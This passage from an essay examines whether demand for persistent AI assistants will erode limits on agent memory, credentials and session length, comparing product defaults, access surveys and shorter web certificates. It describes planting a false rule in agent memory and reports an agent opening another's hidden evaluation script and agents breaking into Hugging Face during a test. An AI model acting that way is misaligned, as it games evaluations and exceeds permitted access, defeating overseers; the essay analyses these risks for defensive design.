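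Planted instructions are the clearest problem. Suppose an attacker gets a false rule into an agent's memory, such as "send refund reports to this address", and the agent can send such reports in 5% of its tasks. If the agent forgets everything after each task, the attack has a 5% chance of working. If the rule stays in memory for 20 tasks and the agent follows it whenever it can, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Expiring the agent's permissions after every task doesn't reduce that chance, because the rule can stay in memory until a later task legitimately grants the permission it needs.

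Some of the knowledge an agent saves also gives it authority. Microsoft's agent saved the customer's credential to memory, where no one checks when replacing passwords, and the credential remained usable no matter how quickly the agent's own tokens expired. A saved belief that "the user always approves refunds" can work like a permission if the agent acts on it.

Microsoft warns that when an agent's memory is shared, a user with few rights can teach the agent a habit that later affects an administrator's session. Microsoft therefore decides which memories an agent can see or change based on who is asking. Shared memory can also be contaminated without an attacker. While developing his system, Xie found that one agent had opened the other's hidden evaluation script, and that software had then saved what the agent learned there as an ordinary lesson for later runs.

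A workable version of the rule has to sort each item by what it lets the next run do.

| What a run leaves | How to treat it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| A team decision in a file that somebody has reviewed | As knowledge | Until the team changes it |
| A lesson the agent wrote for itself | As a suggestion to check against the current task | Until a review date |
| A checkpoint of an unfinished job | As knowledge, with fresh permission needed to resume | Until the job ends |
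| A script that moves money | As a tool that needs fresh permission at each use | Until the next review |
| A saved approval, or a note that amounts to one | As authority | Until the task ends |
| A password or token in a note | As a leak | Delete it at once and replace the credential |

Somebody has to do the sorting, which takes further work, but short notes make it manageable. A person can read a 270-token REM note in a minute or two, whereas the runs behind such notes filled between 55,000 and 170,000 tokens each. Condensing a run also leaves out much of the raw text in which passwords and personal data turn up. For coding agents, the easiest place to keep the notes is the repository itself, because it already records who changed each line and lets the team restore an earlier version. Ding and colleagues point out that the memory systems built for these agents don't use this version history,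 so a team that finds a planted rule in one of them may have no simple way to undo the change.

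## Will demand for persistent assistants wear the limits away?

Sorting through what an agent leaves behind takes effort, and customers rarely ask for it. They ask for assistants that remember them, keep working overnight and don't interrupt, and each limit described so far makes an agent a little worse at one of those things. If customers prefer the less limited product, rival companies may gradually loosen their default limits. People argued about this kind of pressure well before today's agents existed, and two of the best-known works on it reach opposite conclusions.

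### Drexler's services and Gwern's agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people value AI for the jobs it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. A large collection of services could do all those jobs, so he saw little practical reason to build one self-modifying agent with open-ended goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. One way Drexler lists to constrain such systems is to restart them from a saved checkpoint to control what information they retain, which is the idea behind the disposable sandbox.

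The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, had already argued the other side, in reply to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky that AI should advise people but never act. Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If a job takes m minutes of machine work and h minutes of human checking, a machine that is k times faster finishes it in

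h + m/k

minutes, which never falls below h. Suppose an agent works for 50 minutes and waits 10 minutes for approvals, so that waiting takes up 17% of the hour. With a model ten times faster, the job takes 15 minutes and waiting takes up 67% of it. The approvals haven't changed, but they now look like the main thing slowing the company down.

Gwern also argues that agents end up more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from and use outside resources such as long-term memories. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

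The two works disagree less than their titles suggest, because Gwern compares systems that act with systems that only advise, while Drexler compares bounded systems with open-ended ones. A billing agent that corrects accounts for twelve minutes and then loses its access is both an agent in Gwern's sense and a service in Drexler's.

The products of 2025 and 2026 support Gwern on whether AI should act, since companies now sell systems that run code, send email and operate web pages. They are weaker evidence on whether those systems will stay bounded. In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced dots, "always-on agents" that work between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do alone. Each dot has its own cloud computer and no time limit, though its results and resources may be bounded.

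Drexler could reply that the user still sets the goal and reviews the results. He expected competition to push people to delegate fast, "tactical" decisions to machines but keep the strategic ones, because a system that makes excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Dots fit that prediction so far. But an agent can leave every important decision to its user and still have access to the user's mailbox for a year. Drexler also doesn't promise that people will choose the bounded product, and he warns that AI systems will have enormous scope to please the people they harm.

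Gwern's economic argument also applies to some limits much more than others. Exchanging one token for another takes a fraction of a second, so a company gains almost nothing by dropping the exchange, whereas an approval request can hold up work overnight. By this argument, companies would remove prompts and lengthen runs long before they extend token lifetimes. The argument from intelligence has less support, since the tests of memory in coding agents gave mixed results. But people's dislike of repeating themselves, which those tests don't measure, may be the stronger reason for wanting an assistant that remembers.

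### What changed in Claude and ChatGPT

The table below draws mainly on the companies' own announcements, including Anthropic's *Release notes*. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, and Claude in Chrome is its browser extension that lets Claude operate web pages.

| Date | Product | Before | After | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | ChatGPT memory, Plus and Pro plans | Facts that ChatGPT had saved | Past conversations as well | On |
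| 24 November 2025 | Claude in Chrome | Permission requests during a task | One approval can cover a whole plan, and tasks can recur | The user chooses |
| 25 February 2026 | Claude Cowork | The user started each task | Tasks can run on a schedule | The user chooses |
| 2 March 2026 | Claude memory, free plan | No memory of earlier chats | Memory built from chat history | On |
| 7 July 2026 | Claude Cowork | Sessions ran on the user's computer | Sessions run remotely and continue with the laptop closed | Beta, starting with the Max plan |
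| 7 July 2026 | Claude's Microsoft 365 connection | Reading and searching | Sending email, changing calendars, editing files | Off until administrators allow it |
| 25 August 2026 | Claude memory | Separate for chat and Cowork | Shared between them | On for Free, Pro and Max, off for Team and Enterprise |
| 29 September 2026 | ChatGPT dots | Not offered | An always-on agent with its own cloud computer | The user creates one; off for Enterprise |
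| 29 September 2026 | Codex Cloud | A separate container for each task | A reusable set-up, with a separate workspace for each task | Still isolated by task |

Most of the changes that took effect without users doing anything involved memory. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT's memory can now reference all past conversations* describes the ChatGPT change as a new default, and Syracuse University's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It* notes that both of Claude's memory settings were on by default after the March release. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat doesn't erase what ChatGPT remembered from it, so the user has to delete the memory itself.

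Competition clearly played a part in the March change. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted to keep a surge of new users and that ChatGPT already offered memory on its free plan. Anthropic also made it easier for people to copy their histories from other chatbots. This is close to what we would expect from Gwern's argument, although the feature that spread was memory rather than the power to act.

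Someone had to opt in to most of the changes that gave agents more authority or longer runs. Plan approval in Claude in Chrome loosens the limits most directly, because once a user approves a plan, the agent can work without asking again until it finishes. The approval covers only that plan, though, so it is narrower than the permanent "always allow" rules that some coding agents store.

Connections to personal accounts may last longer than any of these. ChatGPT users on every plan have been able to connect iCloud mail and calendars since 27 October 2026, and Anthropic began letting some US subscribers link bank and credit card accounts on 5 November. Neither announcement gives an end date for the connection, though the mail provider or bank may set one and the user can disconnect at any time. But someone who links a mailbox to find one message has little reason to think about the link again.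 OpenAI now also lets a change in a connected app start an automated task.

Limits on sandboxes have held up better. Codex Cloud reuses a project's tools and dependencies but still gives each task an isolated workspace. Amazon added optional fourteen-day sessions but kept its eight-hour default. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*, the merged memory doesn't include Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

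Defaults differ most between individuals and organisations. Anthropic leaves shared memory off for Team and Enterprise customers, and OpenAI leaves dots off for Enterprise. OpenAI also turns its improved memory off by default in healthcare and other regulated workspaces, where members who use it can confine it to a single project. Defaults and availability also vary by location. BGR, a technology news site, found that ChatGPT's saved memories were on by default everywhere except the European Union. At launch, dots were unavailable to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Limits seem to last where an administrator or regulator must agree to remove them. Administrators can still switch these features on with a few clicks, and neither company publishes how many do.

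Anthropic also tightened some controls over the same period. In 2026 it let companies restrict which connectors, and which tools within them, each role may use. It also let them require members to verify a device before steering a coding session remotely, and it began scanning third-party skills for malicious content. It keeps topics such as health out of memory unless the user opts in. These controls limit who may do something or what an agent may touch. No release note from October 2025 to mid-November 2026 announces a shorter default life for a connection, a session or a memory. Release notes tend to cover new features, so a shorter token life might go unannounced, but the pattern suggests customers ask for finer permissions more often than for shorter-lived ones.

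### When a session has no end

Some companies sell tools that limit how long agents have access. Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation* describes two of them. 1Password, the password manager company, supplies secrets to Codex only for a single execution or session. Keycard gives each agent its own identity, ties every action to the user's original request, and expires every token when the session ends. Keycard's chief executive says that its customers don't have to choose between agents they can't govern and agents too restricted to be valuable. He offers no measurements, but the existence of these products shows that some companies will pay for limits.

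These products end an agent's access when its session ends. A session for the billing fix lasts twelve minutes. If the company instead asks an agent to watch the billing inbox and deal with complaints as they arrive, the session and any access tied to it last until somebody shuts the agent down. Access would still end with the session, but it would no longer be short-lived. The limits seem more likely to erode this way than through a decision to issue year-long tokens.

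But an always-on agent doesn't have to keep its access all the time. Zhao and Zhao's software moves an agent's memory between machines, but a human custodian releases the secrets unless that person deliberately delegates the task. The inbox agent could likewise remember every complaint but hold no payment credential until it needs one for a particular refund.

### How many companies use just-in-time access?

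Limits can only wear away where companies have adopted them, and a CyberArk survey suggests that most haven't. CyberArk's press release, *New Study*, reports that only 1% of organisations had fully implemented a modern just-in-time model for privileged access, meaning access to sensitive systems and administrator functions. Censuswide surveyed 500 practitioners in the United States between 11 and 21 November 2025.

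CyberArk sells tools for managing privileged access, so it benefits from a low number. The 1% represents about five people, and the word "fully" excludes any company that has converted most of its systems but not all. A more useful result is that 91% of respondents said at least half of their organisation's privileged access was always on, which leaves at most 9% where temporary access is the norm.

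The survey mostly concerns access held by people. But 45% of respondents apply the same privileged access controls to AI agents as to people, so agents at many of their companies probably have standing access too. A third said they lacked clear policies on AI access. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, and the identity company Strata similarly found that agents were spreading faster than companies' identity systems could adapt. Strata also has a commercial interest.

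CyberArk's respondents also reported pressure on existing limits. Sixty-six percent said that traditional access reviews delayed projects, and 63% admitted that employees bypass controls to move faster. Gwern's economic argument applies here within a single company, where workers remove the slow human step themselves.

### Incidents, auditors and insurers

Incidents lead companies to tighten limits, but they tend to change only the part that failed. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare started replacing its third-party secrets every week. OpenAI removed the shared package service from its evaluations after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Ten weeks after that clean-up began, it launched dots. The decisions are consistent, because a customer's dot isn't an unsafeguarded research model in a hacking test, but the incident evidently didn't turn the company against long-running agents.

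Auditors can apply pressure before anything goes wrong by asking a company to show who has access to what. Cloud Security Alliance's *Killing Standing Privileges* (2025) recommends windows of 30 to 60 minutes for routine administrative changes, a few hours for maintenance, and longer periods only with a documented reason. For each grant, the company should be able to show who requested it, what it allowed, how long it lasted, and what the person did with it. The same rules would cover AI agents. To check compliance, an auditor can pick a few live permissions at random and ask why each one still exists.

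The alliance also names cyber insurance as a driver. This is plausible, since insurers can ask applicants about standing access and charge more if they allow it. But the alliance's summary gives no example of an insurer that has done so for agents.

Auditors have little government guidance to work with so far, because NIST hasn't finished its guide to agent identity. Its general catalogue of security controls tells US agencies to remove or disable temporary accounts automatically after a set period, but each agency chooses the period, so a year would satisfy the wording.

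### How web certificates got shorter

A website's certificate is a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real owner of the site's address. Certificate authorities issue these files under rules they set with browser makers in the CA/Browser Forum. Like a long-lived token, a long-lived certificate is risky because it can stay valid after somebody steals its key or the domain changes hands.

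In April 2025 the forum voted on a proposal from Apple to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five certificate issuers voted yes, none voted no and five abstained (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*). All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) were in favour. The ballot also limits how long an issuer may rely on an old check that the customer controls the domain (Wilson, 2025, *Voting Period Begins*).

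If an issuer may reuse a check for R days and the certificate then lasts L days, a working certificate can depend on a check up to L + R days old. The last column below shows the fewest renewals a year that a company with 500 certificates would need.

| Certificates issued from | Longest life (L) | Longest reuse of a domain check (R) | Oldest possible check | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
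| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days | 459 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days | 913 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days | 1,825 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days | 3,883 |

The cut therefore creates about eight and a half times as much work. Akamai, which sells internet security services, estimates the increase at nine times and concludes that companies can no longer manage certificates by hand.

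Some issuers thought this went too far. TWCA, a Taiwanese authority that abstained, accepted that shorter lifetimes reduce risk but called the step from 100 days to 47 "too drastic". In a statement reproduced in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, TWCA argued that nobody could show users how risky a 100-day certificate would be. It added that websites that failed to automate might give up encrypted connections altogether, which would be worse than using a slightly older certificate.

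Automation made the complaints manageable. Under the ACME protocol, software on the web server requests a certificate, proves control of the domain by placing a value chosen by the issuer where the issuer can find it, and installs the certificate. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, had been issuing 90-day certificates this way since 2015, so the industry had ten years of evidence that frequent renewal worked. Promoting automation was one of the stated aims of the change, according to SiliconANGLE's *Security certificate lifespans to be reduced to 47 days by 2029* (2025). One effect is that the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* page advises staff who still renew by hand to switch to ACME.

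The browser makers' power also mattered. In 2019 the issuers voted down a proposal to cut certificate lifetimes to about thirteen months. Apple then announced that its Safari browser would reject longer-lived certificates issued from September 2020, and issuers had to comply because websites needed certificates that Safari would accept. By 2025 the issuers knew that a browser maker could impose a limit without their votes.

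No company is in that position for agents. Each service decides how long its own tokens last, and a strict service may lose customers to a lenient one. Shorter certificates also caused browser makers little trouble, since websites and issuers did the extra work, whereas a company that makes its assistant forget or ask again annoys its own users. The nearest equivalent would be a few services that almost every business agent needs. If Microsoft and Google refused to issue long grants to agents that read mail, most companies would have to adapt.

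Renewal also means something different for an agent than for a certificate. Hicks explains in *47-Day TLS Certificates* that owners will eventually have to prove control of a domain again for nearly every certificate. A machine can check that completely, so automating it loses nothing. Renewing the inbox agent's access requires checking whether somebody still wants the work done, which only a person or an up-to-date ticket can confirm. If software renews the agent's 15-minute token on every request, L is 15 minutes but R has no limit, and the token may be based on a decision somebody made last January.

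Companies could adapt the forum's second limit by having an assistant ask its user once a month whether each connection should continue, and end the connection if nobody answers. At ten seconds per connection, someone with eight would spend 80 seconds a month answering. Careless users would approve everything, so this wouldn't catch bad permissions, but it would end connections that people had forgotten.

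### Signs of erosion

The easiest evidence to collect is the default settings in product documentation. If AgentCore's eight-hour limit or Mistral's 24-hour limit grows to several days while the typical job still takes minutes, the limit has eroded. A longer maximum that customers must request is weaker evidence, because it may serve only the few jobs that need it. The default settings for company accounts are the most important to watch. Memory and always-on agents are off by default there today, so turning them on by default without an announcement would show that administrators no longer restrain their use.

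Companies can't tell from default time limits whether a session is being renewed indefinitely, so they also need to look at renewals. An issuer can count how many requests it refused and why. If it approves all of 10,000 renewals, either every agent still had work to do or nobody was checking, and reviewing 50 of them by hand would usually show which. The age of the last human decision behind each live credential is more informative. If two companies both use 15-minute tokens, but the typical decision is two hours old at one and five months old at the other, the second effectively has standing access.

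Surveys can show a trend only if somebody repeats the same question. CyberArk's 91% would be a good baseline, particularly if a publisher with nothing to sell ran the later survey and asked about agents separately from people. A fall to 70% over two years would be evidence that the limits are not wearing away, as would a growing share of agents that hold no credentials while idle.

Outsiders can measure certificate lifetimes because issuers record new certificates in public logs, but no similar record exists for agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and the companies that issue tokens could publish, without naming customers, how long a connection typically lasts and what share of renewals they refuse. Those figures would be better evidence of whether demand is wearing the limits away than more surveys of intentions.
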